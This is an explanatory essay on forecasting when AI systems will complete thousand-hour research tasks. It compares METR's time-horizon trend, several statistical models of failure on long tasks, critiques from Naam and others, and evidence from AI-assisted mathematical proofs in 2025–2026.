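All these dates are for tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and are scored automatically. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extending the chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the extended chart implied.

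### Counting doublings to a milestone

Forum forecasters apply the same arithmetic to milestones that nobody has timed. James Oofou assigns each milestone a number of human hours, counts the doublings needed to reach that number from the present horizon, and multiplies by the doubling time. He forecasts that AI researchers will arrive in early 2027.

One can check that date by running the formula backwards to see what horizon AI would have by then. From 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon in early March 2027 would be:

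| Doubling time | Horizon in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| 89 days | about 165 hours |
| 3.6 months | about 125 hours |
| 4 months | about 115 hours |
| 7 months | about 70 hours |

Early 2027 is therefore a reasonable date if an AI researcher needs a horizon of three or four weeks, but far too early if it needs one of a thousand hours. To reach 1,000 hours by March, the horizon would have to double every 39 days, nearly three times the pace reported in November.

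A one-month time horizon could be long enough if a research organisation can divide its projects into month-long pieces and people keep choosing the pieces. It is probably too short for an AI system that has to run a whole project, which can easily take a team half a year and in which later experiments depend on earlier ones. The threshold depends on a judgment about how research works and can't be derived from the trend line.

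Moderate errors in the threshold have little effect on the forecast. Doubling the threshold delays the milestone by only one doubling time, so someone who chose 167 hours when the right answer was 334 would be off by less than four months at the current pace. A larger problem arises if the milestone depends on something besides task length. An AI system might complete month-long programming tasks and still choose poor experiments, and a forecaster couldn't account for that by changing the number of hours assigned to "AI researcher".

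### Replacing the straight conversion with a spline

METR's formula treats difficulty as the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. A statistical re-analysis of October 2026 dropped this assumption and replaced the straight conversion with a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end. In outline, the formula becomes:

p = σ(β × (θ − f(log t)))

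Here θ is the model's ability and f is the spline, which converts the logarithm of human time into difficulty. The 50% horizon is the task length at which difficulty equals ability. If f is a straight line, the result matches METR's.

Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between tasks that take people less than a minute and longer ones, which was already a sign that the straight conversion was imperfect. The short and long tasks came from different collections, so the type of task could have caused the jump as easily as the length.

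A bend in the conversion from ability to time horizon changes the forecast even if AI improves at a constant rate. The three cases below assume that ability keeps rising at the pace that now doubles the horizon every 3.6 months, starting from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026. They are illustrations, not results from the re-analysis.

| Difficulty added by each doubling beyond 40 hours | Doubling time of the horizon | 1,000 hours reached |
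|---|---|---|
| Half as much as before | 1.8 months | May 2027 |
| The same as before | 3.6 months | January 2028 |
| Twice as much as before | 7.2 months | June 2029 |

Each doubling of the time horizon might require a smaller gain in ability than the one before if someone who can organise a week of work already has most of the skills needed for a month of it. It might require a larger gain if long tasks bring new obstacles, such as mistakes that go unnoticed for weeks. If the models' ability rose at the same speed in both cases, METR's chart would appear to show a sudden acceleration in the first and a slowdown in the second.

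The same ambiguity affects past data. Horizons may have doubled faster since 2024 because AI improved faster, because models had reached task lengths at which extra hours add little difficulty, or both. To separate these explanations, forecasters can extend the trend in ability first and then convert the result into hours.

That conversion still has to extend beyond the longest tasks, where no results constrain the spline. One common type of spline continues in a straight line past its last joint, with the slope it had there. That slope would depend on a few very long tasks, and METR's human times for most of its longest tasks have been estimates. If METR overestimated the times of only those tasks, the spline would be too flat at the end and the projected date for 1,000 hours too early.

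## Is a thousand-hour task only a longer version of a ten-hour one?

A forecast that extends the trend to 1,000 hours assumes that AI systems fail at very long tasks for the same reasons they fail at ten-hour ones. Researchers disagree about those reasons. An AI system might make an unrecoverable mistake at any point in a long project, or it might do well until it reaches a step that is too hard. Some forecasters think long projects mainly require a few extra skills, while others think they are made up of shorter tasks. Several of these accounts fit the existing results about equally well but imply very different chances of success at 1,000 hours.

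### A constant failure rate

The simplest account is that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task, counted in human working time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this fits the results of Kwa and colleagues roughly as well as their own curve does. Success then falls off like radioactive decay:

p = 2^(−t / h)

As before, t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon, which here works like a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

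A constant failure rate would make sense if a long task were a chain of steps in which any one failure ruins the whole task. It would also suggest that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes. At a constant rate, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has a 4.2% chance of failing in each hour. To have an even chance of completing a 1,000-hour task, it would have to reduce that to about 0.07%, roughly one-sixtieth of the current rate.

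The formula also predicts that the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The fit is worse for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimates its horizons at about 3.1 hours for 80% and at least 16 hours for 50%, a ratio of at most 0.19. With a constant failure rate and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its 80% horizon would have been about five hours.

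People don't fit the formula well either. The human testers had a horizon of about 1.5 hours. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the average may combine stronger and weaker testers.

Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

p = 2^(−(t / h)^k)

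A k of 1 gives the constant failure rate again, while a k below 1 means the rate falls as the agent gets further into the task. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the constant rate was probably wrong.

At 1,000 hours, the chance of success depends heavily on k. With a 16-hour horizon, it is about 0.025% if k is 0.6 and about 4% if k is 0.37, the human value.

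### One step that is too hard

Jacob Hilton, a former set theorist who works at the AI safety organisation ARC, starts from a different intuition, that a longer task is more likely to contain an unusually hard step because it has more steps. His model is based only on the hardest step in each task.

In a simple version, the task draws one random number for each hour of its length and the AI system draws one for each hour of its horizon. Whichever side has the highest number wins. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so the system's chance of success is:

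p = h / (h + t)

This is the logistic curve that METR uses, with its slope fixed. Doubling the length of a very long task roughly halves the chance of success, whereas a constant failure rate would square it. On this curve, a system with a 16-hour horizon has a 16 in 1,016 chance, or 1.6%, of completing a 1,000-hour task.

Hilton's model predicts an 80% horizon one quarter as long as the 50% horizon, which is almost exactly what METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hilton also compared the slope his model predicts, which is 1 in suitable units, with the slopes that METR's code fitted for 14 AI models. The fitted slopes ran from 0.71 to 1.13, and most were a little below 1, as one would expect if the human times were noisy. He does not claim that his model is complete, since an AI system can also fail on a step that is easier than the hardest one.

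Both kinds of failure occur in mathematics. In a long calculation, an error in any of a thousand routine lines could invalidate the result. Lean removes much of that danger, because it rejects an incorrect line and the AI system can try again. It helps much less with finding the one idea that makes a proof possible, so Hilton's model seems the better starting point for formal proofs of hard theorems.

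### Why the tails matter for a first theorem

The curves can give similar success rates for tasks near the 50% horizon but very different ones for longer tasks. The table shows the curves fitted to Mythos Preview's two horizons, treating 16 hours as exact. The constant-rate curve has no adjustable slope, so it matches only the 50% horizon.

| Task length | Constant rate | Weibull (k = 0.69) | Logistic |
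|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 27% | 32% |
| 100 hours | 1.3% | 9% | 18% |
| 1,000 hours | practically zero | 1 in 170,000 | 3% |

A 3% success rate is too low for dependable work but high enough to produce a first theorem. If a company attempted 200 suitable problems, the logistic curve predicts about six proofs and the other two curves predict none.

The choice of curve also changes the expected date of the first theorem. With the logistic slope used in the table, a system has a 1% chance of completing a 1,000-hour task once its horizon is a little over four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model on METR's tasks in January 2026, already had a longer horizon than that. With a constant failure rate, the horizon would have to be 150 hours, which it will reach around April 2027 if the current trend continues. A forecaster who predicted the horizon correctly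 could therefore still be wrong about that date by more than a year.

Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic curves on 14 AI models, and each fitted better for seven of them. Nobody has tested either curve's tail, and METR's longest tasks are far too short to show which curve holds at a thousand hours. Modelling choices affect results even within the measured range. METR (2026) reported that its March correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less.

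A hundred tasks could be enough for a direct test. If the chance of success at 1,000 hours were 3%, an AI would fail a hundred tasks in a row only about 5% of the time. But it is hard to find a hundred different thousand-hour tasks with known lengths and reliable checks. Open mathematical problems come close, but we can only guess how long they would take.

### A falling failure rate or a mixture of tasks?

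A curve can have a fat tail even if AI systems don't become more reliable as they work, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an AI system's failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. On ten-hour tasks, the system almost always fails the first kind and completes 93% of the second, so its average is 47%. On hundred-hour tasks, its average is still 25%, whereas a single constant failure rate fitted to the ten-hour result would predict about 0.05%.

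Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve alone can't rule out this explanation, but repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If each task has its own constant failure rate, an AI should be as likely to complete a two-hour task twice as a four-hour task once. A higher chance of two successes would suggest that the failure rate rises during a task, and a lower chance would suggest that it falls.

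Zhao found no good evidence in METR's data of a falling rate for any AI model. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the results pointed to a rising rate. That could mean that mistakes accumulate, or that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for humans. The result is fragile. In METR's newer data, it disappears for all ten of the strongest models when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times. Zhao concludes that researchers need to run the same task at several lengths.

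For a first theorem, how much difficulty varies between problems may matter more than what happens within a task. An average success rate of 3% could mean a 3% chance on every problem, or near-certain success on three problems in a hundred. METR's results look more like the second case. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), cited by Zhao, re-analysed them and found that an AI system's runs on one task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Independent runs would have done so in about 60%. A company hoping for a first theorem should therefore try many different problems before it spends heavily on retrying one.

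### Work that splits into parts

In the Planned Obsolescence post *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Ajeya Cotra questions whether most thousand-hour tasks are single tasks. She argues that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A day's work on a simple browser game is also hard to divide. A month-long software project can be divided fairly well, and teams nearly always divide projects that take several person-years.

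If long projects can be split into shorter tasks, AI agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the tasks. A single agent's time horizon would be a poor guide to what a group of agents could do. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, because that time stops growing in proportion to one person's hours once work can be shared. On that view, horizons measured in one person's hours should start to grow faster than exponentially at about the length where projects can be split.

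Cotra doubts that dividing a long project into shorter parts will work completely. People do better work on one part of a project when they understand the rest of it, and she suggests that dividing a six-month project into parts that don't require this understanding might itself take two months. The required horizon would then fall from 1,000 hours to about 330, which would bring the date forward by less than six months at the current pace.

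Splitting a project doesn't by itself make success more likely. Suppose an AI system with a 40-hour horizon splits a thousand-hour project into 25 pieces of 40 hours and has a 50% chance of completing each. It completes all 25 about once in 34 million attempts, as the constant-rate formula predicts. But if it can check each piece and try it up to ten times, it completes each one 99.9% of the time and the whole project about 98% of the time.

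Those figures assume that each retry succeeds or fails independently of earlier attempts. If the system always fails on certain kinds of piece, as GPT-5 did on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, retrying won't help and the system has to divide the work differently.

Writing a known proof in Lean is close to the ideal case for splitting a long task into shorter ones. The published proof supplies an outline, different agents can work on different lemmas (the intermediate results in a proof), and Lean checks each one. The NanoGPT speedrun also splits to some extent, since the total gain came from dozens of separate improvements, each tested by timing a training run.

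An open conjecture may be different, because nobody can list the pieces until someone has the central idea. Cotra herself mentions a mathematician struggling with a hard conjecture for a year as a possible example of a real year-long task.

In the earlier example, the mathematician's tenth approach succeeded after nine failures. If she could have listed all ten at the start, ten AI systems could have tried them at once, and the successful one would have needed only the 200 hours from idea to proof. But if she thought of the tenth only because she understood why the ninth had failed, the attempts had to happen in order, and the task would still take close to the full 2,000 hours. The Riemann proof seems to have involved both kinds of work, since Claude had a much narrower problem to solve once Alpöge had thought of the chain of transformations.

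### Doublings that get faster

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects each doubling of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, to be easier than the last. If an AI system can do ten-year tasks but not hundred-year ones, it must lack some skill that only the longer tasks need. He argues that the number of such skills is finite and that fewer new ones are needed as tasks get longer. Someone who can work well for an hour may still have to learn planning and error correction before taking on a ten-hour project, while someone who can run a ten-year project has little left to learn. If AI systems acquire the missing skills at a steady rate, each doubling must take less time than the one before.

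Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The total time for n doublings is:

total = D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

Kokotajlo suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. Going from 16 hours to about 1,000 takes six doublings. If the first takes four months, the total is 4 × (1 − 0.9⁶) / 0.1, or about 19 months, compared with 24 if every doubling took four months.

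| Each doubling is shorter by | 6 doublings (about 1,000 hours) | 12 doublings (about 65,000 hours) | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 months | 48 months | none |
| 5% | 21 months | 37 months | 80 months |
| 10% | 19 months | 29 months | 40 months |
| 20% | 15 months | 19 months | 20 months |

Assuming that each doubling of the time horizon takes a fixed percentage less time than the last makes a modest difference to forecasts for thousand-hour tasks and a huge one for longer tasks. However small the percentage, the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument for faster growth eventually, but notes that the AI Futures Project's forecasts are very sensitive to the rate of speed-up, on which there is little data.

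It is also unclear what such long horizons mean, because METR bases its human times on successful attempts. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed. An AI system that completed half of all tasks like that would already be better than nearly any person, so it might have no human skills left to acquire.

Hilton thinks the measured horizons give almost no support to an accelerating curve. He attributes the recent faster growth to a temporary boost from reinforcement learning. He also argues that an AI system gets feedback half as often when tasks are twice as long, so training it should take about twice the computing power. Steady exponential growth in computing would then produce steady doublings of the horizon. But he expects growth to accelerate eventually, when AI speeds up AI research.

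He is also unconvinced that any set of skills is enough to complete projects of every length. A project of ten million person-years might be harder than ten projects of a million each, because someone has to combine the ten results. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that he mostly agreed about the data, but that the group's case was conceptual. He found it very unintuitive that going from one million years to ten million would take as much progress as going from one hour to ten.

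Later results haven't settled the argument. The time horizon grew from o3's level to Astra's in about 505 days. At the 2024 doubling time of 143 days, that would have taken about 635 days. If the first doubling took 143 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, it would have taken about 535 days, which is closer to the actual figure. But at METR's January 2026 estimate of 89 days per doubling, it would have taken only about 395 days, so relative to that estimate, progress slowed.

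Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's data, which all fitted about equally well. The average predicted date for reaching a one-month horizon was September 2028 if the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, and November 2027 under one accelerating curve. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates were July 2032 and December 2029. A curve that levels off fitted just as well but almost never reached one month.

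There is some evidence that doublings differ in difficulty, but not in the range that matters for Kokotajlo's argument. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI systems as the time they take humans increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, each doubling adds a nearly constant amount of difficulty. METR's results don't yet show that doublings become easier for week-long or month-long tasks.

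Hilton reopened the question for mathematics in 2026, after AI systems had progressed much faster than he expected. He asked for a careful study of whether the number of hours humans would need to produce the same results had grown faster than exponentially, and said that if it clearly had, that would be substantial evidence against his argument.

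## Does the software trend hold for mathematics and for other research?

The January 2028 date for a 1,000-hour time horizon comes from tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It applies to theorems only if AI systems are about as good at mathematics as at those tasks and improve at about the same rate. Available results suggest that they have improved even faster at mathematics but are well behind at research that is hard to check.

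### Time horizons in other fields

In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons from existing benchmarks in other fields, including mathematics contests, science questions, video understanding, self-driving cars and operating ordinary computer programs through the screen. The benchmarks all had some information about human performance, but few had a measured human time for every task, so the estimates are rougher than those from METR's own benchmarks.

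Figures in Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* give a rough example of how to estimate a 50% time horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. OSWorld is a set of simple computer tasks. People took a median of 112 seconds per task and completed only about 73% of them, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. If AI does worse on longer tasks, it would reach 50% only on tasks somewhat shorter than the median, so its 50% horizon was probably under two minutes.

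METR found that horizons in mathematics contests were close to those for software, then about an hour and a half. Horizons in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, or roughly one to two minutes. METR describes growth in other fields as similarly exponential, but from different starting levels. A gap of 40 to 100 times is between five and seven doublings, so if horizons double every four months, visual computer use would reach any given length about two years after software.

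On these figures, a forecaster could assume that mathematics follows the software trend with almost no delay, but contest problems are short. The AIME, an American contest that METR included, gives students three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each. A horizon of an hour or more is already an extrapolation beyond most of those problems, and forecasting when AI can prove a theorem requires extrapolating much further.

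The method also needs a measure of task length that predicts whether AI succeeds. METR found that price, a possible proxy for length, did not predict AI success on SWE-Lancer, a collection of real freelance programming jobs. Clients may set prices for reasons unrelated to working time, or the longer jobs may not have been harder for AI. A horizon based on price would be meaningless because there is no price at which success falls to 50%. Prize money or fame could have the same defect if forecasters used them in place of human hours for open mathematical problems.

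METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The differences can favour AI too. For example, Epoch AI notes that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is harder than contest problems. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on the whole benchmark rose from about 10% to about 25% during 2025. Tier 4 has the hardest problems, so they should take an expert close to the upper end of the "hours or days" that Epoch intended.

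Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, of which the best AI system solved about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version with 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set in September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the last problem no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

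Hilton's simple formula, p = h / (h + t), gives a rough idea of how fast that was. A system that solves 5% of problems has a horizon one-nineteenth of the time people need to solve them, while one that solves 97.6% has a horizon about 41 times that long. The increase is 770-fold, or between nine and ten doublings in 14 months, about one every six weeks. On METR's software tasks, the horizon grew from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to Astra's 40 hours over nearly the same period, only about four doublings.

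The corrections to the problem set explain little of the difference. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answers that no model could match, the early score on the remaining problems would have been about 9% instead of 5%, which removes less than one doubling from the difference.

A bigger problem is that the formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If a Tier 4 problem takes an expert 24 hours, the formula puts Astra's mathematical horizon at almost 1,000 hours, although the benchmark contains no problem close to that long. A near-perfect score on problems that take a few days is good evidence of reliability at that length, but weak evidence of reliability on problems that take six months. FrontierMath problems also have answers their authors already know, whereas someone who attempts an open conjecture doesn't know whether it is true or whether existing methods are enough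 to prove it.

### Why easy checking helps

The usual explanation for fast progress in mathematics and programming is that a computer can check the results. Bengio and colleagues report that the gains of 2025 were greatest where answers are easy to verify, and that they came largely from reinforcement learning and other improved methods rather than from larger training runs. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt.

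Suppose 100,000 of a model's attempts need to be graded. If a computer takes a minute to check each one, a thousand processors can finish in under two hours. If an expert needs an hour for each, the grading takes 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work. Grading a choice of research direction could take even longer, because it may take months of experiments to find out whether the choice was good.

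Checking also helps after training, when the model works on a new problem. If three of the model's hundred attempts at a theorem are correct, Lean can identify them. Without a check, an attempt chosen at random would have only a 3% chance of being correct.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) divides tasks into three groups. In the first, the AI can check its own work as it goes. In the second, the company training it can mark the result, but the AI can't easily do so itself. In the third, checking is hard for everyone. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, thinks AI performance differs much more between the first two groups than between the last two. If so, being able to test, correct and try again during the work matters more than easy marking during training.

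A theorem with a formal statement belongs in the first group. But Lean can't check whether a true lemma will be useful, so finding a long proof still requires some judgment.

### Hilton's case that mathematics comes first

Before the major proofs of 2026, Hilton argued in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* that, because mathematics is easy to check, AI could be vastly superhuman at it for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s while still doing worse than people at most office jobs. He excluded scenarios in which AI speeds up its own development, as well as catastrophes and agreed slowdowns.

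He counts an AI as "vastly superhuman" if it can take a mathematical problem and return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, provided that a human mathematician could have found an informal version in about ten years. Ten years of human work is roughly 20,000 hours, at 2,000 hours a year. He considered such an AI a serious possibility within four to eight years.

Hilton's first reason is that researchers needed relatively little effort to produce superhuman AI where a computer could easily score the results, as in board games and video games. He thought that, given sufficient scale, two more things would probably be enough for mathematics. One is a way to automatically generate new problems that are varied enough to cover the mathematics people care about and graded finely enough for a model to improve step by step. The other is reliable translation of ordinary mathematical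 language into formal statements, so that a model can't be rewarded for a persuasive but wrong proof. He regarded translation as essentially a programming problem that was not far beyond the models of the time.

Most other work lacks such a marking system. Companies could collect feedback on long real-world projects, but Hilton expected them to need several years to build the infrastructure, whereas nearly everything required for mathematics already existed. He therefore estimated that broad automation could come two to five years after superhuman mathematics, or even later. As a separate check, he extrapolated AI companies' revenue, which was then about 0.01% of the world economy. If it grew tenfold every four years, it would reach about 1% by 2033, which is large for an industry but far from general automation.

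One commenter doubted that translation into formal language was necessary, because AI systems might learn to check informal proofs reliably, as mathematicians do. The same ability might carry over to software and other work that is fairly easy to check, which would shrink the lag. Hilton agreed that formal proof hadn't driven the recent results, but he thought training had depended on problems with known answers, which run out once a model is better than the people who write them.

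Another objection was that AI with superhuman skill at everything easy to check would greatly accelerate AI research, which would then automate the tasks that are harder to check. Hilton had excluded that effect by assumption, so the lag he forecast applies only if the effect is weak. A third commenter reported that some mathematicians consider proving theorems less of a bottleneck than deciding what to prove, and no proof checker can help with that decision.

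The events of 2026 fit the first half of Hilton's argument but give little evidence about the length of the lag. The Riemann proof took about six weeks and relied on Alpöge's plan, so it doesn't meet the two-hour standard. It does show that AI can contribute to mathematics far beyond contest level well before taking over most office work, as Hilton predicted.

### Software projects that take years

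If easy checking is what matters, some software tasks should have much longer horizons than METR's collection suggests. In spring 2026 Redwood Research estimated that the 50% horizon was already between a month and several years for programming tasks that are quick and cheap to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. The estimate lets the AI spend as much on computing and experiments as a person would cost.

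Redwood forecast that at the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of "years to decades" on reasonably difficult tasks of this type, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. A system with those horizons might complete half of two-year projects of this type and still fail one week-long project in ten.

The post's author had expected the horizon on these tasks to be about four times METR's, but now put the ratio at about 20 and considered well over 100 plausible. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so a ratio of 20 gives 240 hours, or six weeks of work, and a ratio of 100 gives 1,200 hours. By this reckoning, AI had come close to a thousand-hour horizon in one narrow field, and perhaps passed it, nearly two years before the date that the general trend gives.

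The evidence includes the author's own trials on two projects that would take people between three and 30 years. After one or two hours of written guidance, AI agents did what looked like three to 12 months' worth of work. One result matched or beat a commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The code quality was low, and the agents sometimes stopped too early or needed reminders about priorities. These are one person's impressions of a few runs, without a human comparison group, so they are better evidence that such projects are possible than of how often they would succeed.

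In a third trial, agents tried to improve a piece of AI research that experts had already optimised. The agents made as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. The author attributes the shortfall to trouble finding good ideas and choosing among them. The agents spent most of their time on small adjustments.

In the large projects, the agents could write tests and then spend a very long time fixing whatever failed. Bad decisions slowed the projects but rarely ruined them. Redwood argues that this has already produced the accelerating doublings that Kokotajlo predicted, because an agent that can always notice and repair its mistakes has no natural limit on task length. Testing and fixing helps much less if progress requires a clever idea, because a failed test shows that something is wrong but not what to try instead.

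Theorem proving is easy to check but often needs new ideas, so Redwood's forecast covers only part of it. The forecast applies best to writing a known proof in Lean, and perhaps to completing a proof after a mathematician has supplied the plan. Its figures are probably much too optimistic for a conjecture that nobody knows how to approach.

### Tasks that depend on judgment

Lee observes that most AI benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks, whereas office work is often connected to other people's work. The goal may change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Research has all these features, particularly at the start of a project.

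Kinniment and colleagues added tasks of this kind to METR's November 2026 tests. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said the weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

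These results show a weakness but are of limited use for forecasting. The score is zero if no design is useful, so it could stay at zero while the designs improved from hopeless to nearly good enough. Similarly, AI systems failed programming benchmarks for years and then improved rapidly. Forecasters would need several rounds of scores that give partial credit to draw a trend for judgment tasks like the one for software.

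Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

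Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. The judges also had their own solutions in mind, which may have made them less open to a different approach, though it made them unusually well qualified to notice a bad one. The split between successful engineering and unsuccessful research is more informative because it matches Redwood's third trial. An AI system could have a long time horizon on a project's programming and still be unable to produce a paper that specialists would accept.

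OpenAI's researchers, who work with these systems every day, give a similar account. They attributed the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra mostly to people, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. The exceptions came from the early stage of training, where some researchers had developed solutions with an AI agent and one said it had suggested important ideas. Another believed he judged ideas better than AI but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

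### Naam's critique

Naam's objection to extending METR's chart is based on data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI agents. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He finds that, for equally capable models, METR's trend would imply 80% horizons 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also argues that the difference is growing.

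OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports his estimate of the level. It reports how often agents completed research tasks on their own, grouped by how long the company estimated a person would need. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's figures. The horizons come from a logistic curve through those two points, with each group placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
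|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October estimate of 16 minutes agrees with Naam's, although he reached his by adjusting OpenAI's figures upwards to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Both 80% horizons in the table are rough because they are much shorter than the tasks used to estimate them.

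His claim that the difference is growing depends on the success rate. At 80%, the horizon hardly changed in seven months. At 50%, it doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. METR's figures rose from at least 16 hours in March to about 40 in September, and both are about 18 times the OpenAI estimates for roughly the same time. The comparison is loose because the March figure is for an Anthropic model, but it shows no sign that the difference is growing at 50%.

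Impossible requests could explain some of the contrast. If a tenth of the tasks researchers delegate can't be done as described, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Better agents would then complete many more long tasks while their 80% horizon stayed short. Researchers may also have started to delegate harder work. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks could have changed as the models improved, which would hide some of their progress.

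Part of the difference in level comes from whose hours are counted. METR says its horizons are closer to what a new employee or outside contractor could do than to what someone who knows the project could do. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, adjusting for the 5- to 18-fold gap that Kwa and colleagues found between contractors and maintainers would reduce the 33-fold difference to about two- to seven-fold. Naam mentions this effect, with a factor of up to ten, but correctly points out that it doesn't explain the whole difference.

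METR makes some of the same points as Naam. It warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, in its November review of Anthropic's internal data, also cautioned that the company's capability index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate real improvement. METR and Naam disagree more about how much weight a forecaster should put on the benchmarks than about what the benchmarks measure.

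Ease of checking does not explain all of OpenAI's results. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 35% of those that involved launching one. They succeeded on 25% of tasks that involved writing software to run finished models for users, although programmers can test much of that code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure, even though communication is harder to check than code. The tasks may differ in length, and people may accept an adequate report more readily than a faulty program. A fair test of the checking argument would compare tasks of equal length.

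OpenAI's data also give a later date for very long tasks. If the 50% horizon started at 2.2 hours in October 2026 and doubled every five months, it would reach 1,000 hours in mid-2030, about two and a half years after the date from METR's trend. The later date is probably a better estimate for the kind of general AI research that OpenAI's staff delegate. It is likely to be too late for theorems, because a mathematician can state the problem exactly and a computer can check the proof. This avoids many of the vague requests and disputed results that lower the agents' success rate at a company.

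## What has AI proved so far, and was it thousand-hour work?

If AI has already done thousand-hour research, it was most likely in mathematics. In November 2025 a notable AI proof settled an easier version of a minor problem, and a year later AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody timed mathematicians on either problem, so any estimate of the human hours must rely on indirect evidence. Even a proof that clearly took the equivalent of 1,000 human hours would not establish a thousand-hour time horizon, which requires AI to succeed on about half of all tasks of that length.

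### The main results

| Date | Result | System and human role | Run time or cost | Checking and standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Erdős problem 124, easier version | Harmonic's Aristotle, alone | 6 hours | Correct in Lean, but easier than the intended problem |
| May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture, disproved | Internal OpenAI model, alone | Proof generated in one shot | Nine mathematicians checked and simplified it |
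| July 2026 | Jacobian conjecture, disproved | Claude Fable 5 with Alpöge | During a football match | Several mathematicians confirmed it |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force can break down | OpenAI agents, credit disputed | 88 hours and $15 million, both as reported | Lean proof; experts disagree about whether it answers the prize question |
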